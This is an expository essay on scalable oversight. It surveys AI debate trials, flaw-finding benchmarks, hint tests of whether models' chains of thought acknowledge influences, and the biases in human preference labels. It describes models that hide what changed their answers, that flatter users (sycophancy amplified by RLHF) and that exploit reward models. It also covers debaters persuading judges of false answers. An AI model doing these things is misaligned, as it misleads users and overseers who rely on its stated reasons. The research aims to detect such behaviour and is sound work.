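Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure, ASD, on 100 school maths problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. The small model GPT-4o mini was the judge, and stronger models argued, some of them with a calculator. To avoid infinite values, the researchers replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which use squared errors and give an ASD between −2 and 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the number of turns and whether the debaters spoke at the same time. A judge with no help scored 1.24, and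 a judge who read one argument for one side scored 1.23. Consultancy scored lowest, at 0.28 to 0.37. The judge in consultancy can question the adviser, and the researchers suspect that this made the judge easier to manipulate.

So debate did much better than consultancy, but less than 0.2 better than no help at all. The trial used only one judge model, and the debaters who argued for false answers were told to do so, so they may not have behaved like a model that has learned to deceive.

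The ASD can detect whether a method rewards a system for giving answer C, but it can also rise when the system gives B instead of A. Suppose a judge gives "no" a probability of 0.8 after reading A but 0.9 after reading B, because patients knowing their treatment sounds like a more serious fault than 20 missing deaths. The same judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 after reading C. The ASD is 0.29 with A as the argument for the truth and 0.41 with B, so a false reason has improved the score. One could apply the same subtraction to two arguments for the same verdict. Here $\log 0.8 - \log 0.9$ is −0.12, which is negative because the judge rewards the bad reason more. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that their framework could cover any behaviour to which people can attach a value, but their trial attached values only to final answers.

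### Asking for the flaw

To compare A with B in this way, researchers have to know beforehand what is wrong with a piece of reasoning. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets that contain this information.

Modified TheoremQA has 95 problems in mathematics, physics and related fields. Each comes with a correct solution and a copy into which GPT-4 inserted an error, which the researchers checked by hand. GPQA Diamond Plus has 191 very hard science questions. Experts, mostly with PhDs, reviewed its flawed solutions and reworked most of them to fool non-experts. For Adversarial MedQA, the researchers picked 319 medical exam questions, 80 per cent of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and two clinicians reviewed each of its answers. CELS has 452 model-written arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. At least two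 experts marked every sentence. Python650 has 648 programming problems, about half with a working program and half with a faulty one. Each program comes with one argument for it and one against it.

Correct answers with faulty reasoning, like B, are common in these datasets. Four of the corrupted TheoremQA solutions reach the right answer despite the inserted error. In Python650, annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the correct verdict on a program. One faulty program in the set is supposed to print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains, but it skips any height equal to the one before. If two of the top three tie, it prints only two lines. A reviewer who rejected the program for sorting the heights in the wrong order would reach the right verdict for a false reason, because the program sorts them correctly.

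The researchers gave models two tasks: classifying a solution, or a sentence in CELS, as correct or flawed, and identifying the error in a flawed one. A Claude model then compared each description of an error with the expert's. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with newer models in a shorter paper under the same title. Their newest models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, date from spring 2025, so current ones may well do better. The table gives their results. F1, the score for the first task, combines the share of solutions a model passed that were correct with the share of correct solutions it passed. A perfect score is 1.

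| Dataset | Verdict: best model (F1) | Verdict: expert (F1) | Error found: best model | Error found: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.937 | 0.548 | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | – | – | 69.1% | 78.5%* |
| Modified TheoremQA | – | – | 87.4% | 90.5%* |
| Python650: programs | 0.981 | 0.984 | – | – |
| Python650: arguments about programs | 0.970 | 0.890 | 76.8% | 59.6% |
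| Python650: bad arguments for the right verdict | – | – | 40.1% | 26.4% |
| CELS: law | 0.901 | 0.907 | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| CELS: Lojban | 0.903 | 0.921 | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| CELS: surgery | 0.936 | 0.940 | 81.9% | 84.6% |

GPQA Diamond Plus and Modified TheoremQA, on which the best models scored 0.799 and 0.872, have no expert verdict score. The starred figures come from the model o3. The researchers showed it the correct and flawed solutions together and asked it to find the first error. Even with that help, o3 disagreed with the experts about a fifth of the time on GPQA Diamond Plus.

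The most informative row covers bad arguments that reach the right verdict. The best model found the error 76.8 per cent of the time when an argument reached the wrong verdict on a program, but only 40.1 per cent of the time when the verdict was right. Human annotators did even worse when the verdict was right. Recchia and colleagues read through the failures and found that both models and people often missed subtle errors when the conclusion was right, though they caution that the annotators disagreed considerably about what the errors were. Still, B seems to be the kind of answer that a judge would fail to reject.

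A judge can also reject a flawed solution without having found the flaw. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o rejected 74.9 per cent of the flawed solutions in GPQA Diamond Plus but identified the marked error in only 41.0 per cent. So for at least 34 in every 100 flawed solutions, it reached the right verdict without giving the experts' reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 95.8 per cent of the flawed solutions, but it also rejected 62 per cent of the correct ones, so its high rejection rate doesn't show that it found the flaws.

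Recchia and colleagues argue that such judges may be relying on rules of thumb that will fail on harder questions. If judges became less accurate as debates got harder, they might simply be confused, or the debaters might be turning to specious arguments because these had begun to win. Accuracy alone would not show which, but researchers who know the real flaws can also check whether the debaters are pointing them out. Coding how judges behave as they read gives further evidence.

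None of this separates A from D, since the two texts are identical.

### Planting a hint

To tell A from D, researchers have to change the question and ask again. They often do this by asking a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, mentions the hint.

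*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that such cues influenced models' answers without appearing in the models' explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

Young tested 12 reasoning models with public parameters on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, using the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 53.9 per cent for sycophancy hints, which play on a model's tendency to agree with the user and so are closest to D's case.

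These percentages depend on the classification method: three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. They also depend on which text is examined. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so a judge who reads only final answers misses most of the acknowledgements. Young suspects that the models suppress the admission, though a final answer is usually shorter than the reasoning and would leave things out anyway.

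The rate of acknowledgement measures faithfulness, meaning how well the reasons a model states match the reasons that produced its answer. If D's model had written, "I say no because you sounded doubtful," it would have been perfectly faithful but no help to someone who wants to know about the drug. The more relevant figure for reason-responsiveness is how often a hint changed the answer at all. Young's total of 41,832 runs equals one run without a hint and six with a hint for each model and question. If the runs were divided that way, hints changed the answer in about 29 per cent of the hinted runs.

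### What an unmentioned hint proves

Many researchers have concluded from such tests that chains of thought are unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. No short text can list everything that influenced an answer, and leaving one influence out doesn't make the rest false.

Suppose that in the drug trial example, the user's doubt led a model to check the report more carefully and find the missing deaths. With a confident user, it would have skimmed the report and answered yes. Under a hint test, its explanation would count as unfaithful, because the user's tone changed the answer and the explanation mentions only the deaths. But the deaths also affected the answer, since this model would have answered yes to a doubtful user if the company had counted everyone. D's model would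 still have answered no.

Zaman and Srivastava tested their claim on three small models. By the usual hint test, at least 80 per cent of the explanations were unfaithful. They then replaced all the reasoning in those explanations with three dots, which changed the answer for more than a fifth of them in many settings, and for 60 per cent in one. In a second test, they adjusted a model's parameters to make it unlearn a single step of the reasoning. For one of the three models, at least half of the explanations they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had edited reasoning by cutting it short, adding mistakes and paraphrasing it. By Young's account, they found that its influence on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

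Such edits test whether the written reasoning affects the answer, not whether the reasoning is good. The answer from C's model might depend on every word of a terrible argument. A's model might have reached its answer before it wrote anything, so deleting the text would change nothing even though the missing deaths had determined the answer.

In another of their tests, which gave the models more attempts, Gemma 3 4B mentioned a professor's suggested answer at least once in 16 tries for close to 90 per cent of cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model with only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor on each try would reach about the same figure ($1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$), and a judge normally reads one answer. Zaman and Srivastava respond to the possible objection that this amounts to picking favourable runs. They reply that extra attempts barely helped the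 small models when the hint was in the question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares, so the kind of hint seems to determine whether a model can mention it at all.

Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides a hint's influence into two routes. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the same question with a hint, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the reasoning the model writes for each, and let $p_h$ be the probability it then gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

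$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

To measure the direct effect in the drug case, one would give the model the doubtful user's question with the reasoning it had written for a confident user. To measure the indirect effect, one would give it the confident user's question with the reasoning it had written for the doubtful user. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on every task, so some of the professor's influence reached the answers through reasoning that never mentioned him.

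So the reasoning did affect the answer, but that doesn't show that D's model was responding to good reasons. A user's doubtful tone might lead the model to write a one-sided argument, which might then lead it to say no. In that case, the user's tone would have determined the answer even though the reasoning was a cause of it.

If a hint changes the answer but goes unmentioned, the explanation is therefore incomplete, though the stated reasons may still have influenced the answer. A mentioned hint proves even less, because a model can note a professor's opinion and reach its answer independently. Both inferences also depend on correctly identifying whether a text mentions the hint. The model that Zaman and Srivastava used for this agreed with their own labels 80 per cent of the time, but such agreement is easy to reach when few texts contain a mention. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported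 were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. Their conclusions held when they reran the tests that interfered with the reasoning, using only explanations that contained no hint words.

### Two rates for two kinds of edit

Hint tests change something that should make no difference, so a model that said yes to every question would never fail one. A fuller test also changes things that should make a difference. Its results fit into two rates:

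$$s = \frac{\text{relevant edits after which the answer changes as it should}}{\text{all relevant edits}}$$

$$i = \frac{\text{irrelevant edits after which the answer changes}}{\text{all irrelevant edits}}$$

A perfectly reason-responsive model has an $s$ of 1 and an $i$ of 0, so $s - i$ is 1. A model that always answers yes scores 0 on both, and one that answers by coin toss scores about 0.5 on both, so $s - i$ is about 0 for either model.

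For the original drug question, the relevant edit could make the company count everyone, and the irrelevant edit could make the user sound confident. A's model changes its answer only after the relevant edit and scores 1. D's model changes its answer only after the irrelevant edit and scores −1. If B's model said no because it had misread who knew about the treatment, it would still say no after either edit and score 0.

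Accuracy and $s - i$ can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose two models, a follower and a reader, judge 100 trial reports, half of which describe flawed trials. The follower reads the data properly in 40 reports and goes by the user's tone in the other 60. The users have heard rumours about the trials, so their tone points to the right answer in 57 of those 60, and the follower gets 97 verdicts right. The reader ignores tone and never calls a sound trial flawed. But in 20 of the reports the layout would make it miss an exclusion, and 10 of those trials are flawed, so it gets 90 right.

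Researchers can then make two separate edits to each case. One turns a flawed trial into a sound one or a sound trial into a flawed one. The other reverses the user's tone.

| | Correct verdicts | $s$ | $i$ | $s - i$ | Correct verdicts once tone is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 97% | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 70% |
| Reader | 90% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 90% |

The follower responds to the data only in the 40 reports where it reads them. The reader responds to the data in 80 reports, and tone never affects its verdict. The last column shows how the models would do with new users who have heard no rumours, and whose tone is therefore right only half the time. The follower would then get 70 reports right, made up of the 40 where it reads the data and half of the other 60. A developer who rewarded correct verdicts on the original set would have preferred the follower.

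The difference between the rates can also be the same for models that work differently. The model with a second process on standby scores 0 on the original question, as does a model that says no to everything. When the test is run starting from each of the four combinations of trial and tone, both of its rates are 0.5, the same as for a model that answers by coin toss. Researchers can avoid confusing these models by reporting which edits changed which answers and by including cases where both features change at once.

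### Who decides which edits are relevant

Someone has to sort the edits before $s$ or $i$ can be calculated. A statistician can do this quickly for the drug trial, but the professor's hint is harder to classify. Zaman and Srivastava chose the hinted option at random from those the model hadn't picked, so they knew the hint didn't reflect any expertise. The model couldn't tell this, and a real professor's opinion is some evidence about a question in her field.

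If the professor's remark changes 30 answers out of 100, the model's score depends on how the researchers class the remark. If they class it as irrelevant, the model has an $i$ of 0.30 and was too easily led. If they class it as relevant, the model has an $s$ of 0.30 and wrongly ignored the professor the other 70 times. Similarly, metadata that seems to give away the answer key is excellent evidence of which option the examiner will accept, but whether it is a good reason depends on whether the user wants the right letter or an answer worked out from the science.

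Even when everyone agrees about a consideration, editing it without changing anything else can be difficult. Adding the 20 missing patients to the report also changes the death rate and may remove the long footnote about exclusions, so the edit would also count towards the $s$ of a model that merely gives less weight to reports with long footnotes. The person who designs the edits can detect this only by suspecting the footnote and varying it separately.

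Experts are the obvious people to do the sorting, but they are slow and don't always agree. The clinicians who reviewed the MedQA answers for Recchia and colleagues reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, and the two assigned to a question chose the same answer only 60.8 per cent of the time. Experts who disagree about the answer are unlikely to agree on every change that ought to alter it. Leaving the sorting to the judge whose verdicts trained the model would take less of the experts' time, but the test would then miss whatever the judge missed. A judge who saw nothing wrong with excluding early deaths would class that edit as irrelevant, and A's model would lose marks for responding to it.

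Sorting the edits thus requires the same prior view of good reasons as the definition, but $s$ depends on that view more than $i$ does. Two cardiologists who disagree about a drug can still agree that a model shouldn't reverse its advice because the user sounds doubtful. Researchers can therefore often estimate $i$ without an answer key, but to estimate $s$, someone has to say which way the answer should have changed.

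## Direct human labelling

In direct human labelling, a rater can convey what she knows about good reasons only through her verdict, usually a rating or a choice between two answers. Suppose a statistician compares answer A on the drug trial with C, the confident yes. She chooses A because the 20 missing deaths account for all of the drug's apparent benefit. Another rater chooses A because it is shorter. Both produce the label "A is better than C", and the two labels have the same effect on the reward model.

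A rater's reason therefore affects the reward only if it changes her choice. If the statistician likes brevity so much that she would have chosen A anyway, her discovery has no effect on the reward. But if, over many comparisons, she keeps choosing answers that identify missing patients, even long and clumsy ones, the reward model can learn to score such answers more highly.

### What the rater believes about the answer

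A label also depends on what the rater thinks an answer contains. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to learn to grasp a ball. People who watched it on video sometimes approved when the hand was in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it.

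Lang and Forré treat an output as a bundle of features, each of which the rater values to some degree. In simplified notation, the value of an output $y$ by the rater's own standards, and the value she actually gives it, are

$$G(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k(y)\,R_k, \qquad \hat{G}(y) = \sum_k \epsilon_k(y)\,R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is how much she values feature $k$, $\lambda_k(y)$ is how much of that feature the output has, and $\epsilon_k(y)$ is how much she believes it has. Say she gives 2 points for identifying a real flaw in the trial and 1 for clear writing. Answer A does both and deserves 3. Answer B is clear but falsely claims that the patients knew who was getting the drug, so it deserves only 1. If she doesn't check the report, she will believe B's claim and give it 3 as well, rewarding a false reason even though she values the right things.

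Lang and Forré propose modelling the rater's beliefs and treating her label as feedback on the behaviour she thought she saw. If developers knew that she mistakenly thought the flaw B pointed out was real, they could read her label as approval of answers that identify real flaws. The proposal is still theoretical, and they accept that nobody can model a rater's beliefs precisely.

### Stand-ins, witnesses and legislators

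How much a rater's false belief matters depends on her role. Coyne distinguishes three accounts of that role, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators try to give the verdicts the designers would have given with more time. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. These labels can track good reasons only as well as the designers do. If the designers judged 100 trial reports and missed a decisive exclusion in 30 of them, an annotator who made no mistakes would agree with them on only 70 and would fall below the 75 per cent threshold.

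Annotators can instead serve as witnesses, whose verdicts give the designers evidence they lack. Coyne recommends this for factual questions, such as whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine, and it suits the drug trial too. Designers should then choose raters for their expertise and take their disagreement seriously. A majority vote can also help. If each rater is right 60 per cent of the time and errs independently, the majority of 11 raters is right about 75 per cent of the time. But if persuasive prose lowers each rater's accuracy to 40 per cent, the majority's accuracy falls to about 25 per cent.

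Raters can also give evidence about what a community thinks, which is useful for judging whether a joke would offend people but less useful for the drug trial. If a rater correctly predicts that most readers will find the company's analysis convincing, she is right about the readers, but a model trained on her label would learn the wrong answer about the drug.

On Coyne's third account, annotators have authority. A representative panel, chosen at random, decides how a model should behave, much as a small legislature would. Developers have a reason to follow the panel's decisions because of who made them, whether or not the decisions are correct. Coyne suggests this approach for political controversies, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. In such a case, the panel's verdict can be legitimate even if its members had poor reasons.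 But the panel can't settle whether a drug works, because voting that the flawed trial was sound wouldn't change how many patients died.

Only labels that serve as evidence about facts are meant to track good reasons for a factual answer. In practice, instructions often don't specify which role annotators have. Coyne gives the example of OpenAI's request that annotators make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose standard to apply. One rater might apply what she takes to be company policy on medical advice, while another checks the figures and a third imagines what a patient would like to read. Training then combines their labels as if they had all answered the same question.

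Coyne recommends a separate labelling process for each quality. Statisticians could judge whether an answer about a trial is accurate, and the designers could decide how formal it should sound. Coyne acknowledges that somebody still has to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to tone. If accuracy gets too little weight, a charming false answer will still outscore an accurate one.

### Confidence, length and second thoughts

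Raters' judgments are good evidence about an answer only if the facts influence them more than the style does. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in model outputs and another group rate the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. Quality scores fell most when a model refused a reasonable request, and much less when an answer contained factual errors or misrepresented information in the request.

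In a second experiment, the researchers secretly told the models to answer in either an authoritative, persuasive style or a cautious, uncertain one. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, by the crowdworkers' count | By the researchers' count |
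|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most there. Cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers admit they were not strictly unbiased judges, and the models are from 2023, but a rater would accept answer C under these conditions. Assertiveness also correlated with higher quality scores, at 0.68. That figure alone doesn't show whether assertiveness raised the scores or better answers sounded more assertive.

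Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked at many features at once by reanalysing PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president. Its 1,396 participants first stated how much they valued seven qualities in an AI's answers, not including length, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. They gave "factual and informative" an average importance of 89 out of 100.

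Yet length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. This figure controls for which model wrote the answer, where it appeared on the screen and 11 other features of the text. Similarity to the prompt, a rough measure of relevance, came next at 3.69 points. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual.

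They may have been right, since a longer answer has room for more facts. Chen and colleagues had no independent check of accuracy, and they analysed existing ratings of models from late 2023, so they can't show that length itself raised the scores. Not every dataset shows a strong preference for length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in hh-rlhf, a public collection of human preferences from Anthropic, chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

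A rater who responds to reasons should also give the same verdict again if nothing relevant has changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers, then compared them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better. The three-day delay is an irrelevant change, so by the measure used earlier for models, these raters had an $i$ of about 0.32. However, the sample is tiny, and the raters were asked which answer they would rather receive, a question on which people can reasonably change their minds.

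Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that such inconsistency often doesn't average out, as developers often hope it will, because people answer survey questions even when they have no settled opinion, and those answers then lean in a particular direction. In the two datasets they examined, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The judgements were about harm, so the figures may not carry over to factual questions.

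Agreement between raters doesn't rule out such errors either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same biases. If all 11 members of the panel have two minutes for a 30-page trial report, they may all miss the exclusions and agree perfectly, and their majority judgement would then be no more reliable than any one member's.

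### Agreement with the user

Human labels may be a cause of sycophancy, which leads D's model to say no to a doubtful user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) described pairs of answers from the hh-rlhf dataset by 23 features, including whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They used these features in a statistical model to predict which answer the annotator had chosen. The model was right for 71.3 per cent of held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of the annotator's choice.

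This doesn't show that the annotators chose badly, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded answers in hh-rlhf and two other datasets using a method that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. The pressure towards agreement seems real but local, and it varies with the topic and how the labels were collected.

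Where raters do prefer agreement with a false belief, the reward model learns that preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the route mathematically. A simple case shows the idea. Suppose doubtful users ask about sound trials, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the answer that wrongly confirms the doubt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model fits these labels best with a gap of

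$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

in favour of the wrong answer. More labels from the same raters would only make the estimate of this gap more precise.

The risk seems greatest when the rater is also the user, as in PRISM. A doubtful user has her own opinion in mind when she rates an answer that contradicts it. Developers could reduce this risk by showing a separate rater the trial report and the answer but not the user's message, since the rater can't reward agreement with an opinion she hasn't seen. But she also couldn't tell whether the answer addressed what the user wanted to know.

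### How a majority can lose a reason

Developers can lose a good reason when they combine raters' verdicts, even if the raters are careful and unbiased. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose an answer claims that neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug, and cites a page on the company's website. Three raters have to decide whether the claim is well supported. They agree that a claim is well supported if it has a source and the source supports it.

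| | The claim has a source | The source supports it | The claim is well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Rater 2 thinks the page is too vague to support the claim. Rater 3 thinks the page is clear enough but doesn't count a company's own website as a source. Each rater is consistent, but taking the majority view on each question means accepting both premises and rejecting the conclusion that follows from them.

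If developers collect only the verdicts in the last column, they will train the model not to make this claim, even though most raters reject each objection to it. The label doesn't correspond to any reason the group as a whole would accept. A reward model trained on many such labels might learn to penalise company websites, vague wording, or perhaps citations in general.

Developers could instead ask the raters to vote on each premise and work out the conclusion from the results. Suppose both premises are true, and each rater judges each premise correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Three raters who vote on the conclusion will accept it about 70 per cent of the time. If they vote on the premises, they will accept both about 80 per cent of the time. But if one premise is false, voting on the premises does slightly worse, because the raters wrongly accept the conclusion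 about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when they vote on the conclusion.

So votes on premises aren't always more accurate, but they preserve information about which premise failed. They also require someone to identify the premises beforehand and know how they combine.

### Marking each step

Step labelling avoids some of this preparation, because the model sets out its own premises as it reasons and the rater marks each one. The method developed in mathematics, where it is usually clear whether a step is right. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers for school word problems. Both approaches led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but differed in how often the reasoning was sound. Among solutions with the right final answer, the best method reduced the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4 per cent,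 from 14.0 per cent in the best earlier results. This reduction required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them.

These solutions are the mathematical counterpart of answer B, so this is direct evidence that what people label affects the quality of a model's stated reasons. It doesn't show that the written steps were what led the model to its answers.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI turned to harder, competition-level problems in 2023. They released 800,000 human labels on individual steps and trained a reward model to estimate the probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct. The score for a whole solution of $T$ steps was the product

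$$R(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

A solution with nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 scores only 0.18, even if its final answer is right.

The researchers used this reward model to pick the best of many attempts at each problem. Its picks were right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers. The team didn't use these rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions, and judged the picks only by their final answers. The result therefore shows that step labels help to select correct answers, but it doesn't show whether they produce a model that reasons better.

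Later experience has been mixed. DeepSeek's researchers listed step-level reward models among the unsuccessful attempts in their 2025 report on R1. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, and they warned that models would learn to exploit such a reward model. Recchia and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the benefits extend from mathematics to fields such as medicine and law. They also warn that even experts in the subject often struggle to check AI-generated solutions, so people who label steps may miss the mistakes in answers like B.

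Omissions are also hard for raters to catch. Answer C could include a four-step argument for its yes: (1) 30 of the 480 treated patients in the analysis died, or 6.25 per cent; (2) 50 of the 500 patients on placebo died, or 10 per cent; (3) the first rate is lower than the second; (4) therefore the drug lowers mortality. The first three steps are true, and the fourth seems to follow from them. A rater can reject the fourth only if she knows that the company left out 20 patients, and there is no step about them for her to mark.

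### Putting the reasons into the label

Developers can also ask raters to explain their verdicts. In *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt include explanations of why an output is wrong among the kinds of feedback that RLHF can use. They say such explanations would help where people may prefer a short, simple answer to a scientific question over a more accurate one. Developers could use written rationales to tell the statistician who noticed the missing deaths from the rater who liked brevity.

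A rationale is useful only if it is true, and people don't always know why they chose something. PRISM's participants rated how much each quality had mattered in their choice. Chen and colleagues found that these reasons closely matched how participants perceived the chosen answer, with a standardised association of 0.55, but hardly matched measured features of the text. Someone who said she chose an answer because it was factual did think it was factual, but may have thought so because it was long. Poor measurement may explain part of the mismatch. The proxy for "factual and informative", for example, was the density of numbers and capitalised words.

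More concrete comments were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations did give length less weight when they rated later ones. This suggests asking raters which sentence or fact decided their choice, rather than for a general quality. Someone else can also check the rationale "it leaves out 20 deaths" against the trial report.

Researchers can also observe raters as they read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) combines preference labels with estimates of which words an annotator looked at. One annotator, comparing two answers about flavourings for beef patties, focused mainly on a strange remark that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon", yet she chose the answer that contained it. Records like this show what a rater noticed, but not whether it counted for or against the answer. They could still rule out some explanations. For example, a rater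 who never looked at the page with the numbers of patients can't have based her verdict on the missing deaths.

A labeller's rationale doesn't affect the reward if developers store it and train only on the choice. For it to have an effect, they would have to discard or give less weight to labels with bad rationales, or train the reward model to predict the rationale as well as the choice.

Rubrics give raters reasons to consider before they judge an answer, and Hosking and colleagues found some evidence that this helps. Crowdworkers who had checked answers for a list of errors gave overall quality scores that were more closely related to those errors than the scores of people who hadn't seen the list. So a rubric can direct a rater's attention to considerations she would otherwise neglect.

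Asking a rater to mark each item doesn't guarantee that she judges each one separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, which don't depend on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression early and let it influence their other judgments. A rater who finds answer C impressive could therefore give it good marks on every item.

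Some participants in the sandwiching trial asked the chatbot for quotations, and developers can require the model to quote the passage each answer relies on. The rater then checks whether the quotation is genuine and supports the claim. This check works against B but less well against C, which could accurately quote the table with 6.25 and 10 per cent. A quotation can show that a consideration exists, but not that nothing else in the report outweighs it. To find the exclusions, the rater would have to read more than the passage the model chose.

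### The four answers under each kind of label

Answers A to D are invented, so the following table is based on reasoning about how each kind of label works, not on an experiment. The raters check answers against the full trial report unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Kind of label | A: right, for a good reason | B: right, for a false reason | C: confident but wrong | D: same text as A, but follows the user's tone |
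|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall choice, careful rater | High | Lower than A | Low | Same as A |
| Overall choice, rater who trusts confident prose | Uncertain | About the same as A | High | Same as A |
| Marks for each step | High | Low | Low, if the rater objects to the inference | Same as A |
| Rubric with an item on excluded patients | High | Some credit for the verdict | Low | Same as A |
| Rubric with an item on who knew about the treatment, rater who doesn't check | Some credit for the verdict | High | Low | Same as A |
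| Required quotation, rater who reads only the quotation | High | Low | High | Same as A |

A and B rank in opposite orders under the two rubrics. The second rubric has no item for the reason that matters, and B satisfies its one item with an unchecked claim. Requiring quotations exposes B, which other methods can easily miss, but doesn't catch C, which is usually easier to detect.

D gets the same reward as A in every row because the two texts are identical. Across the four combinations of trial and tone, A's model is right all four times and D's model twice, so a rater who checks the reports will approve of A's model twice as often. But D's model agrees with the user all four times and A's model twice. If the users do the labelling and reward agreement, they will approve of D's model twice as often.

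## Model-written critiques and recursive reward modelling

People who mark each step of answer C can't mark the 20 missing deaths, because no step mentions them. A second model, acting as a critic, can read the trial report and point out that the analysis leaves out 20 treated patients, which gives the rater a specific claim to check. Finding the exclusion herself in a 30-page report might take her an hour, but confirming it takes a minute once she knows the page.

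However, somebody has to train the critic, and a critique can be as false as the answer it criticises. Recursive reward modelling is a proposed way to train such helpers.

### Helpers that help to train their successors

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe the procedure as a series of rounds:

1. People judge outputs on a task they can judge unaided. Developers train a reward model on these judgements and use it to train a first system, $A_1$.
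2. People judge outputs on a harder task with help from $A_1$. Developers use these judgements to train $A_2$.
3. $A_2$ helps people to judge a harder task still, and so on, with $A_{k-1}$ always helping to train $A_k$.

Critiques are only one kind of help. In an example from the paper, developers want to train a system to write fantasy novels, but people would have to read a whole novel to judge it, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so people can train the helpers first. For the drug trial, one helper could list every patient the analysis excludes and another could recalculate the death rates.

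Whoever divides the judgement into parts has to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks for exclusions, training could change how the new system handles them in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest that one system could propose a division and another could point out what the division omits.

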